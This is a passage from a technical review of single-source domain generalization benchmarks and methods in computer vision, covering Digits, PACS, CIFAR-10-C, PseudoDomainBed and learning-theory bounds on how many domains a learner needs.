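3. *Test on four other collections.* These are SVHN (photographs of house numbers), MNIST-M (MNIST digits mixed with random colour patches), SYN (computer-generated digits) and USPS (handwritten postal codes).
4. *Average the four accuracies*, with equal weight.

*Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018) set the pattern for single-source tests. Its ERM baseline, trained on MNIST, got 28.3% on SVHN, 54.8% on MNIST-M, 40.6% on SYN and 78.9% on USPS, for a mean of 50.7%. USPS looks much more like MNIST than SVHN does, so two methods with the same mean can perform very differently on the individual datasets.

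### Adversarial data augmentation

The method that Volpi and colleagues proposed starts from the worst-case goal, but limits it to distributions near the source distribution $P_0$:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(\theta;(x,y))].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\rho$ for the largest shift the network should withstand. The distance $D$ measures how far the examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. This movement is measured in the network's last hidden layer, not in pixels, so a digit can change colour completely and still count as close if its features barely move. Changing an example's label counts as an infinite distance.

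Nobody can search through all such distributions, so Volpi and colleagues replace the limit $\rho$ with a price $\gamma$ on distance. The search then splits into a separate problem for each image $x_0$ with label $y_0$. If $g(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$, the hardest nearby version of $x_0$ is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \Big\{ \ell(\theta;(x,y_0)) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\|g(x)-g(x_0)\|_2^2 \Big\}.$$

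Training alternates between finding such images and learning from them:

1. Train the network for 100 steps on the current data.
2. Hold the weights fixed and change the pixels of the training images by 15 steps of gradient ascent on the expression above. This raises the network's loss while keeping the features close to the originals.
3. Add the new images to the training set with their old labels.
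4. Repeat this $K$ times, then train on everything.

With $\gamma = 1$ and $K = 4$, the method scored 33.5% on SVHN, 58.4% on MNIST-M, 44.1% on SYN and 76.8% on USPS. Compared with ERM, it gained between 3.5 and 5.2 points on the first three, which differ most from MNIST, and lost 2.1 on USPS. All 44 combinations of $\gamma$ and $K$ that Volpi and colleagues report scored below ERM on USPS. They attribute this to training for the worst case, which explores images far from MNIST and neglects those close to it.

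The objective is designed for good performance only within the distance $\rho$, and SVHN may lie outside it. *AdvST* (Zheng, Huai and Zhang, 2023) plotted the features of images generated this way and found that most stayed very close to MNIST and covered little of the four targets, which would explain the small gains.

### Digits scores since 2018

Later methods make much larger changes to the images. *Progressive Domain Expansion Network for Single Domain Generalization* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) introduced PDEN, which trains a series of generator networks to restyle the digits. AdvST combines up to three of 12 standard image operations, such as rotation and translation, and adjusts their strength rather than individual pixels to make the images hard for the network. *Dealing with the Evil Twins* (Cho and Chunara, 2025) went back to RandAugment, which picks standard operations at random,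 and changed how the network learns from the resulting images.

| Method | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (Volpi and colleagues) | 28.3 | 54.8 | 40.6 | 78.9 | 50.7 |
| Adversarial data augmentation, 2018 | 33.5 | 58.4 | 44.1 | 76.8 | 53.2 |
| M-ADA, 2020 (adds a generative model) | 42.6 | 67.9 | 49.0 | 78.5 | 59.5 |
| L2D, 2021 (generates new styles) | 62.9 | 87.3 | 63.7 | 84.0 | 74.5 |
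| PDEN, 2021 | 62.2 | 82.2 | 69.4 | 85.3 | 74.8 |
| AdvST, 2023 | 67.5 | 79.8 | 78.1 | 94.8 | 80.1 |
| Cho and Chunara, 2025 | 63.9 | 77.8 | 80.5 | 93.4 | 78.9 |

L2D and PDEN differ by 0.3 points on average, but L2D is 5.1 points ahead on MNIST-M and 5.7 behind on SYN. No later method in the table matches L2D on MNIST-M. Zheng and colleagues trained ordinary networks on each of the five collections and found that learning from MNIST-M transfers poorly to SYN, and vice versa.

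Most of AdvST's advantage comes from its ready-made operations. The method scored 59.3% without them and 77.0% with them, and its two extra loss terms added the last three points. People designed these operations from what they know about how pictures tend to vary, so the gain from them reflects that knowledge more than anything the algorithm found in MNIST.

Cho and Chunara's result has a different cause. They noticed that a network can forget one alteration while learning the next. When they trained a network on digits rotated 45° one way and then on digits rotated 45° the other way, accuracy on the first set fell to 25.2%, compared with 98.7% when the second round repeated the first rotation. To reduce this forgetting, they save a snapshot of the weights, later find the 80% that have changed most, and average those with their saved values. With the same random operations, this raised the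 mean from 71.8% to 78.9%.

Baseline scores vary between papers here too. RandAugment scores 71.8% in Cho and Chunara's table and 66.4% in the tables for PDEN and AdvST. Later papers also report 54.6% for the 2018 method and 49.3% for ERM, a lead of 5.3 points, whereas the setting above leads the original baseline by only 2.6 points.

The protocol was still in use in 2026. That year, *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (Heidari, Zhang and colleagues) compared single-source generalization to a lottery, because models tend to do well on targets that resemble their augmented training data and poorly on the rest.

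### Train-on-one testing

The second form reuses the datasets of the multi-source benchmarks. On PACS it works as follows:

1. Choose one domain as the source, such as photographs, and set part of it aside for validation.
2. Fine-tune a pretrained backbone, usually ResNet-18, on the rest.
3. Test the network on each of the other three domains.
4. Repeat with each of the other domains as the source, and average the twelve scores.

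Some comparisons stop after step 3. Zheng and colleagues and Cho and Chunara use only photographs as the source in their main PACS tables, so their averages there aren't comparable with averages over four sources.

The term "leave-one-domain-out" is used for both multi-source and single-source tests. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Let Synthetic Data Shine*, train on one PACS domain, test on the other three, and call this "the standard leave-one-domain-out protocol". The survey by Zhou and colleagues defines the term broadly enough to cover both tests. A reader can usually tell which one was run from the ERM row. With ResNet-18 on PACS, ERM averages about 80% when three domains are sources and about 49% when only one is. Column headings can also be ambiguous, since a column marked "A" may mean that the network was trained on art or that it was tested on art.

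The choice of source matters more than most choices of method. The table shows the mean accuracy over the three targets for each PACS source. The ERM and PAPT results come from *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which introduced PAPT. DRSF is the method of Li, Xiao and colleagues. PAPT and DRSF both add pictures from a text-to-image generator to the training data. PDOL is an earlier method, included for comparison.

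| Method | From photos | From art | From cartoons | From sketches | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 33.7 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 34.2 | 49.3 |
| PDOL | 60.1 | 78.8 | 82.7 | 62.9 | 71.1 |
| PAPT | 62.1 | 69.8 | 78.6 | 80.3 | 72.7 |
| DRSF | 63.5 | 80.3 | 82.7 | 64.9 | 72.9 |

On PACS, ERM scores almost twice as high when trained on art as when trained on photographs. On VLCS, its score ranges from 45.0% with Caltech101 as the source to 76.7% with VOC2007, but on Office-Home the range is only 50.3% to 59.4%. PAPT's mean on PACS is 1.6 points higher than PDOL's only because it does better with sketches as the source. Averaged over the other three sources, PAPT scores 3.7 points lower.

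A method can help with one source and hurt with another. Volpi and colleagues also tested their method on SYNTHIA, a set of computer-generated street scenes, where the task is to label every pixel. When trained on highway scenes at night, the method beat ERM on all ten targets, by 8.6 points on average. When trained on spring scenes from a New York-like city, it did worse than ERM on nine of the ten, by 2.3 points on average. The later SYNTHIA comparison by Li, Gao and colleagues uses three highway sources and no city source, so it doesn't test whether newer methods avoid this failure.

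Baselines also vary more between papers than in the multi-source tests. ERM trained on PACS photographs averages 46.4% in Cho and Chunara's table and 33.7% in Xu and colleagues' table. (Cho and Chunara's table contains the same three scores as the example at the start.) The 2018 adversarial method scores 50.9% in Cho and Chunara's paper and 37.8% in Zheng and colleagues' paper. Both gaps are about 13 points, so only comparisons within one table mean much.

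### Corrupted, re-rendered and re-collected test sets

In the third form, the source is a standard dataset and the targets are altered or new versions of it. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the usual target is CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. Li, Gao and colleagues trained every network on the CIFAR-10 training set, used the clean test set for model selection, and scored the selected network on the corrupted images.

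| CIFAR-10-C test | ERM | RandAugment | PDEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corruptions, severity 1 | 87.8 | 91.7 | 90.6 |
| All corruptions, severity 3 | 75.5 | 85.8 | 87.0 |
| All corruptions, severity 5 | 56.1 | 74.9 | 77.5 |
| Fog, severity 5 | 65.9 | 86.0 | 69.6 |
| Defocus blur, severity 5 | 53.7 | 89.3 | 82.2 |
| Shot noise, severity 5 | 35.4 | 56.0 | 81.3 |

RandAugment leads under mild corruption and PDEN under severe corruption. At the highest severity, PDEN leads by 2.5 points overall, but it trails by 16 points on fog and leads by 25 on shot noise. RandAugment's operations change contrast and sharpness but add no noise, which may explain this pattern and fits the lottery that Heidari and colleagues describe.

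The clean and corrupted images in a corruption test show the same objects, so harder subject matter can't explain a drop in accuracy. But this overlap also means that model selection here used the clean versions of the target images, which is a mild form of leakage. A validation set drawn from the training images would avoid it.

For ImageNet, the experimenter trains a network on the original photographs, or downloads one, and tests it without further training on several variants:

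- *Corrupted:* ImageNet-C applies artificial corruptions to ImageNet photographs.
- *Re-rendered:* ImageNet-R has 30,000 images in other styles, such as paintings and cartoons, and ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 sketches. ImageNet-R covers only 200 of the 1,000 classes, so a paper should state whether the network could still answer with the other 800.
- *Re-collected:* ImageNet-V2, which appeared earlier in the OoD-Bench results, contains new photographs gathered in much the same way as the originals. Here the new pictures may simply be harder.

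These tests take little compute because they can all use the same trained network. They measure different things, so an average over corruptions, sketches and new photographs would be as hard to interpret as the average over the digit datasets.

### What a single source rules out

Leave-one-domain-out selection is impossible with one source, so settings must be chosen using either source data or an oracle. Source data is little help because, as Li, Gao and colleagues note, a network can be 99% accurate on MNIST and only 30% accurate on SVHN. That leaves about one point of MNIST accuracy to separate good settings from bad ones.

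Volpi and colleagues acknowledge that $\gamma$ "cannot be properly cross-validated", so they train seven networks with different values of $\gamma$ and, for each test image, use the prediction of the most confident network, which requires no target data. Li, Gao and colleagues plot accuracy on the four target collections against the number of generated domains and against three loss weights. They use 20 generated domains, the largest number on the plot. Accuracy had levelled off by then, so the exact number probably matters little, but setting a loss weight from such a curve amounts to using an oracle.

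Methods that look for agreement between domains also serve no purpose when there is only one source. CORAL has no pair of domains to compare, so its penalty is zero and it becomes ERM. The same happens to MMD, and GroupDRO puts all its weight on the only domain. In the Office-Home results that Xu and colleagues list, CORAL and ERM have identical scores for all four sources (55.6%, 52.8%, 50.3% and 59.4%). MMD and GroupDRO also match each other on every source, with a mean 0.3 points below that of CORAL and ERM. A single-source table that includes these methods may seem to compare more methods than it does, because several rows are reruns of the baseline.

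Generated domains make such penalties usable again by providing data to compare with the source. Li, Xiao and colleagues, for example, use MMD to match features between source images and generated ones. The network then learns to ignore the changes the researchers chose to generate, which may not match those in the target.

### Augmentation that imitates the target

Suppose the source is photographs and one target is sketches. An edge filter turns a photograph into lines on a plain background, so a network trained on filtered photographs should do better on sketches, but it may have learned nothing that would help with X-rays or night-time photographs. DomainBed bans augmentation on Rotated MNIST because augmentation can imitate the target domain in the same way.

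Image generators make this kind of imitation easy. Li, Xiao and colleagues made 5,014 images in the four PACS styles by prompting Stable Diffusion with phrases such as "a sketch of a [class_name]" and "a cartoon drawing of a [class_name]". With these images added, the training data include imitations of all three target domains, whichever domain is the source.

Xu and colleagues start PAPT from three styles (watercolour, oil painting and pixelated images) rather than naming the PACS styles. PAPT then learns new prompts that produce styles unlike those it already has. Two other starting lists changed the PACS mean by at most 0.6 points, which suggests that the exact words matter little. But every list has a style close to a PACS target, such as oil painting, ink drawing or line art, so the experiment doesn't show how PAPT would perform without one.

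In an ablation in the same paper, Xu and colleagues tested how much a generator can contribute even without style prompts by adding images made with the plain prompt "a photo of a [class]".

| Source | Source images only | With generated photos | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 34.0 | 40.2 | 6.2 |
| Art | 58.6 | 59.2 | 0.6 |
| Cartoons | 66.4 | 68.8 | 2.4 |
| Sketches | 27.5 | 66.9 | 39.4 |

When sketches are the source, photographs are one of the three targets, so the generator directly supplies training data for a target. This can explain at most part of the 39.4-point gain, because even a rise from 0% to 100% on photographs would add only 33.3 points to a mean over three targets. Accuracy on art or cartoons must have risen too. Colour and texture, which the sketches lack, probably helped on all three. Either way, the test no longer measures what a network can learn from sketches alone.

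Imitating the target doesn't always help this much. Li, Xiao and colleagues also tested object detection in street scenes, with clear daytime images as the source and four other combinations of light and weather as targets. They generated 11,233 images of conditions that had the same names as those in the benchmark. Simply adding these images to the training data raised the mean score on the targets from 25.3 to 25.9. Their full method reached 32.2, and 34.7 with an additional domain adaptation technique, so most of the gain on this task came from how they used the images. They don't report the effect of simply adding generated images for PACS, where DRSF leads the best earlier method in their table by 1.5 points.

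Some of this can reasonably be treated as legitimate prior knowledge. Every single-source method needs an assumption from outside the data, and a well-informed assumption is better than a vague one. A company that builds driving software knows that its cars will encounter fog and would be careless not to prepare for it. Similarly, BigAug, a method for segmenting medical scans, varies image quality, appearance and spatial configuration in training, based on the observation that scans differ mainly in these three ways.

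The argument for calling it leakage is that the sketches in PACS stand in for a domain that nobody anticipated. A researcher who knows the target domain is sketches and prepares for them is doing something close to domain adaptation, with a description of the target in place of unlabelled images. Li, Gao and colleagues object to hand-picked augmentation, including BigAug's, because someone has to choose its type and strength with the target in mind, which is hard to do for a new task.

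Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different claims. If a paper claims that its method handles a stated list of expected conditions, imitating those conditions is good engineering, and the test should measure how well the imitation carries over to real data. If it claims that the method generalizes to unseen domains, the list must not come from the test. It helps to ask whether the researchers could have written the list before they saw the benchmark. For a third task, labelling every pixel in street scenes, Li, Xiao and colleagues used prompts for fog, rain and snow and tested on three collections of real street photographs. Anyone working on driving could have chosen those prompts in advance. Their four PACS styles are hard to defend this way, because nothing about a set of photographs suggests cartoons and sketches in particular.

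Two controls would help readers judge the remaining cases. Researchers can train ERM on the same generated images, as Li, Xiao and colleagues did with a standard detector. They can also remove the style that matches a target and measure accuracy on that target again. If most of the gain disappears, it came from imitating the target's style.

Using the same augmentations on several datasets also helps. Zheng and colleagues drew on the same set of standard operations for every dataset. With photographs as the source, AdvST beat the 2018 adversarial method by 26.3 points on PACS (64.1% against 37.8%) but by only 2.8 on DomainNet (27.1% against 24.3%). On quickdraw, DomainNet's domain of rough doodles, AdvST scored 5.9%.

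## What additional source domains contribute

ERM scores far higher in multi-source tests than in single-source ones. The first row of the table comes from PseudoDomainBed, which Enomoto adapted from DomainBed for training on a single source. The second row comes from the first version of the DomainBed results. Both use ResNet-50.

| ERM trained on | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
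| One domain | 60.6 | 56.3 | 53.4 | 32.2 |
| All domains but the target | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 | 47.2 |
| Difference | 16.8 | 29.4 | 14.1 | 15.0 |

It is tempting to conclude that a variety of domains is worth about 19 points on average. But the two rows differ in several other ways:

- *Amount of data.* A network trained on three PACS domains has about 7,500 images on average, and a network trained on one has about 2,500. DomainBed also draws a batch from every source at each step, so with three sources the network processes three times as many images in the same number of steps.
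- *Closeness of the nearest source.* For ERM on PACS, art is a much better single source than photographs. Art is among the sources for three of the four targets in a leave-one-domain-out test, but it is the source in only three of the twelve train-on-one scores. A multi-source network could therefore score higher just because its training data nearly always include a good source.
- *Batch normalization.* DomainBed freezes these layers. Enomoto keeps them working as usual, which is common practice in single-source experiments.
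- *Tuning.* DomainBed searches 20 random settings for every target, whereas Enomoto uses default settings. Both select models on held-out source data, but with one source those data cover only one domain.

### Separating variety from quantity

A controlled comparison fixes the number of training images and changes only how many domains they come from. For a given target:

1. Train one network on $n$ images from a single source, and repeat this for every source.
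2. Train another on $n/k$ images from each of $k$ sources.
3. Train a last one on all the images that the $k$ sources have.
4. Use the same backbone, tuning, augmentation and number of steps throughout.

If the target accuracies are $A_{\text{one}}$, $A_{\text{mixed}}$ and $A_{\text{all}}$, the total gain splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{one}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{mixed}})}_{\text{more images}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{mixed}} - A_{\text{one}})}_{\text{more domains}}.$$

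The result also depends on which single source goes into the formula. A mixture can beat the average source just by containing the best one, but it can beat the best source only if combining sources helps. However, nobody can identify the best source without labelled target data, so the average is the more realistic baseline for someone who has to choose without it.

PACS limits this design to small training sets. Its smallest domain, photographs, has 1,670 images, or 1,336 after an experimenter sets 20% aside for validation. If every domain must be able to serve as the only source, $n$ can't exceed 1,336, and three sources then contribute about 445 images each. Sun, Leng and colleagues (2023), in *CIFAR-10-Warehouse*, assembled a much larger collection of 608,691 images in 180 domains, all with the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They collected 143 of the domains by searching seven image services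 for a class in a given colour, sometimes as a cartoon, and generated the other 37 with Stable Diffusion. Most domains have between 1,000 and 6,000 images. An experimenter could take a total of 3,000 images from one, ten or thirty domains and still have at least 150 domains left as targets.

### What the comparisons found

Adding source domains usually helps when the total amount of training data isn't held constant. In *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with ERM on one, two and three sources from PACS, Office-Home and Digits-DG, which combines four datasets of digits. They also tested six sources, three of them made with MixStyle, which blends the feature statistics of two real domains. In most cases, the gap between target error and source training error shrank as the number of sources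 grew.

There were two exceptions. The results fluctuated without a clear trend when PACS photographs were the target, and the number of sources mattered less when Office-Home clipart was the target. Wang and colleagues conjecture that photographs resemble one of the sources so closely that the number of sources doesn't matter, and that none of the sources covers clipart well. They didn't test either explanation.

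The experiment can't separate the effect of more varied sources from that of more images, since Wang and colleagues don't describe equalizing the number of images. They also measure the gap between training and target error, which can shrink without any improvement on the target. If a network trained on one source has 0% training error and 30% target error, and a network trained on three has 5% and 30%, the gap falls from 30 points to 25 although target error is unchanged. This effect may be small, because a pretrained ResNet-18 probably fits all these sources well after 50 passes through the data, but reporting target accuracy would have avoided the problem.

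Enomoto kept the total number of training images equal by comparing a network trained on $n$ images from a single domain with one trained on $n/3$ images from each of three domains. Both used spectral decoupling (SD), an algorithm that penalizes large network outputs. Accuracy with three real domains rose steadily with $n$ on all four datasets, while accuracy with one domain didn't rise consistently and depended heavily on which domain was used. For some source domains, the single-domain network was more accurate than the three-domain network.

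This result is weaker evidence about variety than it seems, because only the single-domain images were augmented with IPMix, which mixes other patterns into an image without changing its label. In ordinary single-source training on PACS, IPMix raises accuracy from 56.3% to 65.9%. The single-domain wins may therefore come from IPMix, and a fair test would have applied it to both sets of images. Enomoto also concludes that artificial variety can replace real domains once there is enough data, which is hard to reconcile with single-domain accuracy that didn't rise consistently with more data.

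A cleaner comparison comes from outside computer vision. In *REVELIO*, Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues (2026) trained networks to use signals such as heartbeat, skin conductance, gaze and pupil size to tell whether a person was doing an easy or a demanding task. The data came from 96 recording sessions with 83 people. The four domains were a laboratory memory test called the n-back, a driving simulator and two video games, *Overcooked! 2* and *Hogwarts Legacy*.

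The scores are areas under the ROC curve (AUROC). An AUROC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen high-load example a higher score than a low-load one, so guessing gets 0.5. Removing the target domain from training lowered the AUROC on every target, but by very different amounts:

| Target | Trained on the target domain | Trained on all the others |
|---|---|---|
| n-back | 0.766 | 0.713 |
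| Driving | 0.879 | 0.411 |
| *Overcooked! 2* | 0.784 | 0.719 |
| *Hogwarts Legacy* | 0.878 | 0.786 |

Oppelt and colleagues then cut the multi-source training sets down to the size of each single source, with the same number of examples per class. Four targets, three possible single sources for each, and two network sizes gave 24 comparisons.

| Comparison at equal size | Change in AUROC from mixing sources | Significant |
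|---|---|---|
| Driving is the single source | +0.25 to +0.51 | 6 of 6 |
| Driving is the target | −0.10 to −0.17 where significant | 4 of 6 |
| All others | +0.02 and +0.03 on average for the two network sizes | 2 of 12 |

Adding back the rest of the data changed the AUROC by 0.004 on average. The full multi-source network significantly outperformed the best single-source network in only one of eight comparisons.

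So mixing sources mainly protected against an unlucky choice of source. Adding other tasks would have helped a great deal if the only source was driving, but hardly at all if it was one of the games. Mixing hurt performance on the driving target, where the multi-source network scored 0.411. That is below chance, so the network ranked a low-load example above a high-load one more often than not.

Most of the significant results come from driving, which is an unusual domain because its study had mostly different participants from the gaming study, a different recording period and a different setup. Oppelt and colleagues estimate that these differences account for about a fifth of the loss on driving, by comparing it with the loss on the n-back, which both groups performed. The size-matched results come from only one study of four tasks, and their significance tests account for variation between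 participants but not for random variation between training runs.

The same paper shows how much one source close to the test domain can help. When Oppelt and colleagues trained on the driving study and tested on the gaming study's n-back, removing the driving study's n-back recordings from training lowered the AUROC by a further 0.22 to 0.35. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that domain generalization methods on CIFAR-10-Warehouse consistently improved on the baseline for test sets close to the training data, but helped less on distant ones.

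Training described as "multi-domain" may also include the target domain. When Oppelt and colleagues trained a smaller network on all four tasks, it scored 0.845 on driving, against an average of 0.484 for networks trained on other domains. But its training data included driving sessions from other people, so the 0.845 measures generalization to new people. The table above gives the much lower score for generalization to a new task.

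### PseudoDomainBed

If real domains are expensive to collect, artificial ones might serve instead. PseudoDomainBed tests this with *pseudo-domains*, artificial domains made by transforming the images of a real one. At each training step:

1. Take a batch of images from the single source and apply DomainBed's usual augmentation.
2. Make several copies of the batch and apply a different transformation to each. One copy may stay as it is.
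3. Treat each copy as a batch from a separate domain.
4. Pass the batches to a multi-source algorithm, such as CORAL or IRM, and update the network with that algorithm's loss.

Three of the transformations imitate the styles in PACS. AdaIN style transfer makes an image look like a painting while keeping its shapes, CartoonGAN turns it into a cartoon, and an edge detector extracts its outlines. The others are general augmentations, including MixUp, CutMix, RandAugment, IPMix and RandConv, which passes an image through a random filter.

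Enomoto first screened the transformations on VLCS, using the original images as one domain and a transformed copy as the other. IPMix, RandConv and TrivialAugment improved on ERM with most algorithms. CutMix usually made results worse, and MLDG, which simulates domain shift during training by holding out some sources, did worse with every transformation. Transformed copies of photographs may prepare a model poorly for images from a different collection.

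The main experiment uses two combinations of source domains. The smaller has three domains: the original images and two separately drawn IPMix versions. The larger adds the three style domains. RIDG, listed in the table below, encourages the network to base its decision on similar evidence for every image in a class.

| Training on one source, ResNet-50 | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | Average |
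|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.6 | 56.3 | 53.4 | 32.2 | 50.6 |
| IPMix as ordinary augmentation | 64.6 | 65.9 | 55.6 | 34.9 | 55.2 |
| ERM, original + IPMix domains | 64.6 | 63.4 | 55.1 | 36.6 | 54.9 |
| ERM, with style domains added | 64.9 | 69.9 | 55.4 | 31.1 | 55.3 |
| RIDG, original + IPMix domains | 63.4 | 64.8 | 55.4 | 37.2 | 55.2 |
| RIDG, with style domains added | 61.7 | 71.8 | 55.2 | 31.7 | 55.1 |
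| SD, original + IPMix domains | 65.6 | 64.1 | 56.7 | 37.1 | 55.9 |
| SD, with style domains added | 61.4 | 69.7 | 55.6 | 30.5 | 54.3 |

With all the pseudo-domains, ERM rises from 56.3% to 69.9% on PACS but falls from 32.2% to 31.1% on Terra Incognita, a drop within the error margins. The row above is a better comparison because it shows what the style domains add to IPMix. They raise ERM by 6.5 points on PACS and lower it by 5.5 on Terra Incognita. These differences are well beyond chance, and RIDG and SD show the same pattern. Terra Incognita's domains are camera locations, and all its images are photographs. Training a network to cope with cartoons and outlines may make it lose details it needs to recognize a small animal at night.

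Accuracy on PACS rose a lot even though Enomoto left out the augmentation that imitated each target: style transfer for art, CartoonGAN for cartoons and edge detection for sketches. Direct imitation of the target therefore doesn't explain the gain. This control addresses part of the concern about leakage through augmentation discussed earlier, but the choice of styles was still based on PACS. A researcher who had started from Terra Incognita would have been very unlikely to choose cartoons.

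Treating the transformed images as separate domains seems to add little beyond the augmentation. SD with IPMix domains had the highest average, 55.9%, but IPMix alone averaged 55.2%, and the margins of error are too wide to tell them apart. On ImageNet, SD with IPMix domains averaged 37.2% over seven altered test sets, compared with 36.9% for IPMix alone. It did better on six of them and 2.4 points worse on the seventh, a set of corrupted images. Changing the backbone had a larger effect. With a vision transformer, ERM without pseudo-domains averaged 59.3% on the four datasets, although it was no better on Terra Incognita.

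Enomoto also compared how algorithms rank in the two settings, using the original images and one IPMix domain for the single-source setting. Averaged over the four datasets, algorithms that scored higher with real domains tended to score higher with pseudo-domains. This suggests that someone with a single source can use published multi-source results as a rough guide to which algorithm to try. The correlation is weaker evidence that the algorithms use real and artificial variety in the same way, because algorithms that are hard to train would do badly in both settings and produce the same pattern.

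The approach assumes that every transformed copy is a different domain. Enomoto notes that a weak transformation leaves the images close to the originals, so an algorithm may train the model to ignore differences that don't matter.

### How many domains are enough

The experiments above use at most a handful of source domains. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) uses learning theory to study how many a learner would need. The learner sees domains drawn at random from a large family and must find a classifier that works on nearly all the others. The paper assumes that at least one available classifier does reasonably well on every domain, though it need not be the best on any of them.

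The answer depends on how freely a classifier's success can vary from one domain to the next. Let $\mathrm{err}_D(h)$ be the error of classifier $h$ on domain $D$, $\tau$ the highest acceptable error and $\alpha$ a safety margin. The available classifiers *shatter* a set $S$ of domains if, for every subset $E$ of $S$, one of them satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}_D(h) < \tau - \alpha \;\text{ for all } D \in E, \qquad \mathrm{err}_D(h) > \tau \;\text{ for all } D \in S \setminus E.$$

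Classifiers shatter a set of domains when every combination of successes and failures on those domains is possible. The *domain shattering dimension* is the size of the largest set that the classifiers shatter.

In an invented example with two hospitals, $\tau = 30\%$ and $\alpha = 10\%$, so an error below 20% is a success and an error above 30% is a failure.

| Classifier relies on | Error in hospital A | Error in hospital B |
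|---|---|---|
| The disease itself | 10% | 10% |
| A scanner marking that is informative only in A | 10% | 40% |
| A scanner marking that is informative only in B | 40% | 10% |
| An irrelevant detail | 40% | 40% |

All four combinations of success and failure in the two hospitals occur, so the dimension is 2, and a classifier's success in hospital B can't be inferred from its success in A. Without the two classifiers that rely on markings, every remaining classifier would succeed in both hospitals or fail in both. The dimension would then be 1, and data from either hospital would be enough to pick the right classifier.

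Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of domains a learner needs grows roughly in proportion to this dimension. Suppose it sees $n$ random domains, has enough data from each to estimate errors well, and picks the classifier whose worst error over those domains is lowest. If the dimension is $d$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the share of new domains on which its error exceeds $\tau$ is at most a constant times

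$$\frac{d\,\log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

They also show that no learner can do much better in general, although this lower bound sometimes requires adding a few domains to the family. For a fixed margin, the dimension is at most proportional to the VC dimension, the standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is. So any set of classifiers that can be learned within one domain can also be learned across domains, given enough domains.

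Three source domains are few because a bad classifier can succeed on all of them by chance. A classifier that fails on a quarter of all domains has a $0.75^3 = 42\%$ chance of succeeding on three random ones. It takes 11 random domains to bring this chance below 5%, and 29 if the classifier fails on a tenth of domains. These figures are for a single bad classifier, and the dimension matters because a flexible network can represent many of them. Adding more images from the same three domains doesn't reduce these chances. Similarly, the error bound that Wang and colleagues derive has a term that shrinks only as the number of domains grows.

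The learner in this theorem minimizes its worst error across domains, and it can succeed where ERM fails. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, one classifier has an error of 30% on every domain, and another has 0% on half the domains and 50% on the rest. ERM selects the second because its average error is only 25%, even though it does no better than chance on half the domains.

The guarantee depends on the sources and future targets being independent draws from the same distribution over domains. Randomly chosen clinics in a large network might come close to meeting this condition, but the four styles in PACS don't, because people chose them to be different. Hospitals that share their data are also seldom a random sample of all hospitals. The dimension is hard to compute too, so no one can use the theorem to work out how many domains a ResNet-50 needs.

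### When the domains are not a random sample

In the follow-up *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) consider diagnostic tools built at large research hospitals for rural patients whom those hospitals never see. They drop the assumption of random draws and let an adversary choose both the sources and the target. No learner can then guarantee a low error, because the sources might all be identical and the target completely different.

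The paper therefore sets a relative goal. Each source rules out every classifier whose error on it exceeds a threshold $\beta$. On any target, the learner must do at least nearly as well as the worst remaining classifier. In the hospital example, with a threshold of 20%, two classifiers remain after training on data from A: one relies on the disease and the other on A's marking. The classifier that relies on the marking has an error of 40% in B, so the learner's error there is guaranteed only to be at most slightly above 40%. Adding data from another hospital with the same scanner marking as A would rule out neither classifier. Adding data from B would rule out the one that relies on A's marking and lower the guaranteed limit on error in B to about 10%.

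On this view, a source domain helps only by ruling out classifiers, so ten similar sources can help no more than one. This fits the results of Oppelt and colleagues, who found that adding domains often changed very little.

Dwork and colleagues also work out how many labelled examples the learner needs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it is

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\,k\,\big(d + \log(1/\delta)\big),$$

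where $k$ is the number of sources, $d$ now stands for the VC dimension, and $\alpha$ is an error that at least one classifier achieves on every source. If the survivors may fail on a share $\gamma$ of the sources, $1/\gamma$ replaces $k$. With 1,000 sources and an allowance of 1%, the learner needs about a tenth as many examples. But the comparison is then with a larger set of survivors, whose worst member may do worse on the target, so the promise is weaker.

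In the worst case, a labelled sample from the target doesn't reduce the number of source examples needed unless it is large enough to learn from on its own. Real sources and targets are usually more alike than in the worst case, so a small target sample may still be useful.

The 2025 theorem bounds the actual error on most new domains if they come from the same pool as the sources. The 2026 result covers every possible target, but its guarantee is weaker when the sources are less informative.

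### Which test answers which question

A single-source test suits someone who has data from only one source and wants to know how well an augmentation or some other outside assumption makes up for the missing variety. Because results depend heavily on the choice of source, they should be listed by source so that users can check the one most like their own.

A leave-one-domain-out test suits someone who already has data from several places and plans to use the model in another similar place. It is also the natural test for algorithms such as IRM and CORAL, which work by comparing real domains. The score is most informative when there are many domains and nobody picked them for being unusual.

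A hospital network can't learn from either a multi-source or a single-source test whether it should pay for data from one more hospital. It could train one model with 1,000 extra scans from a new hospital and another with 1,000 extra scans from the hospitals it already has, then test both on hospitals that supplied no training data for either model. If the two models do equally well, the network can buy whichever scans are cheaper.

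## Benchmarks built from field data

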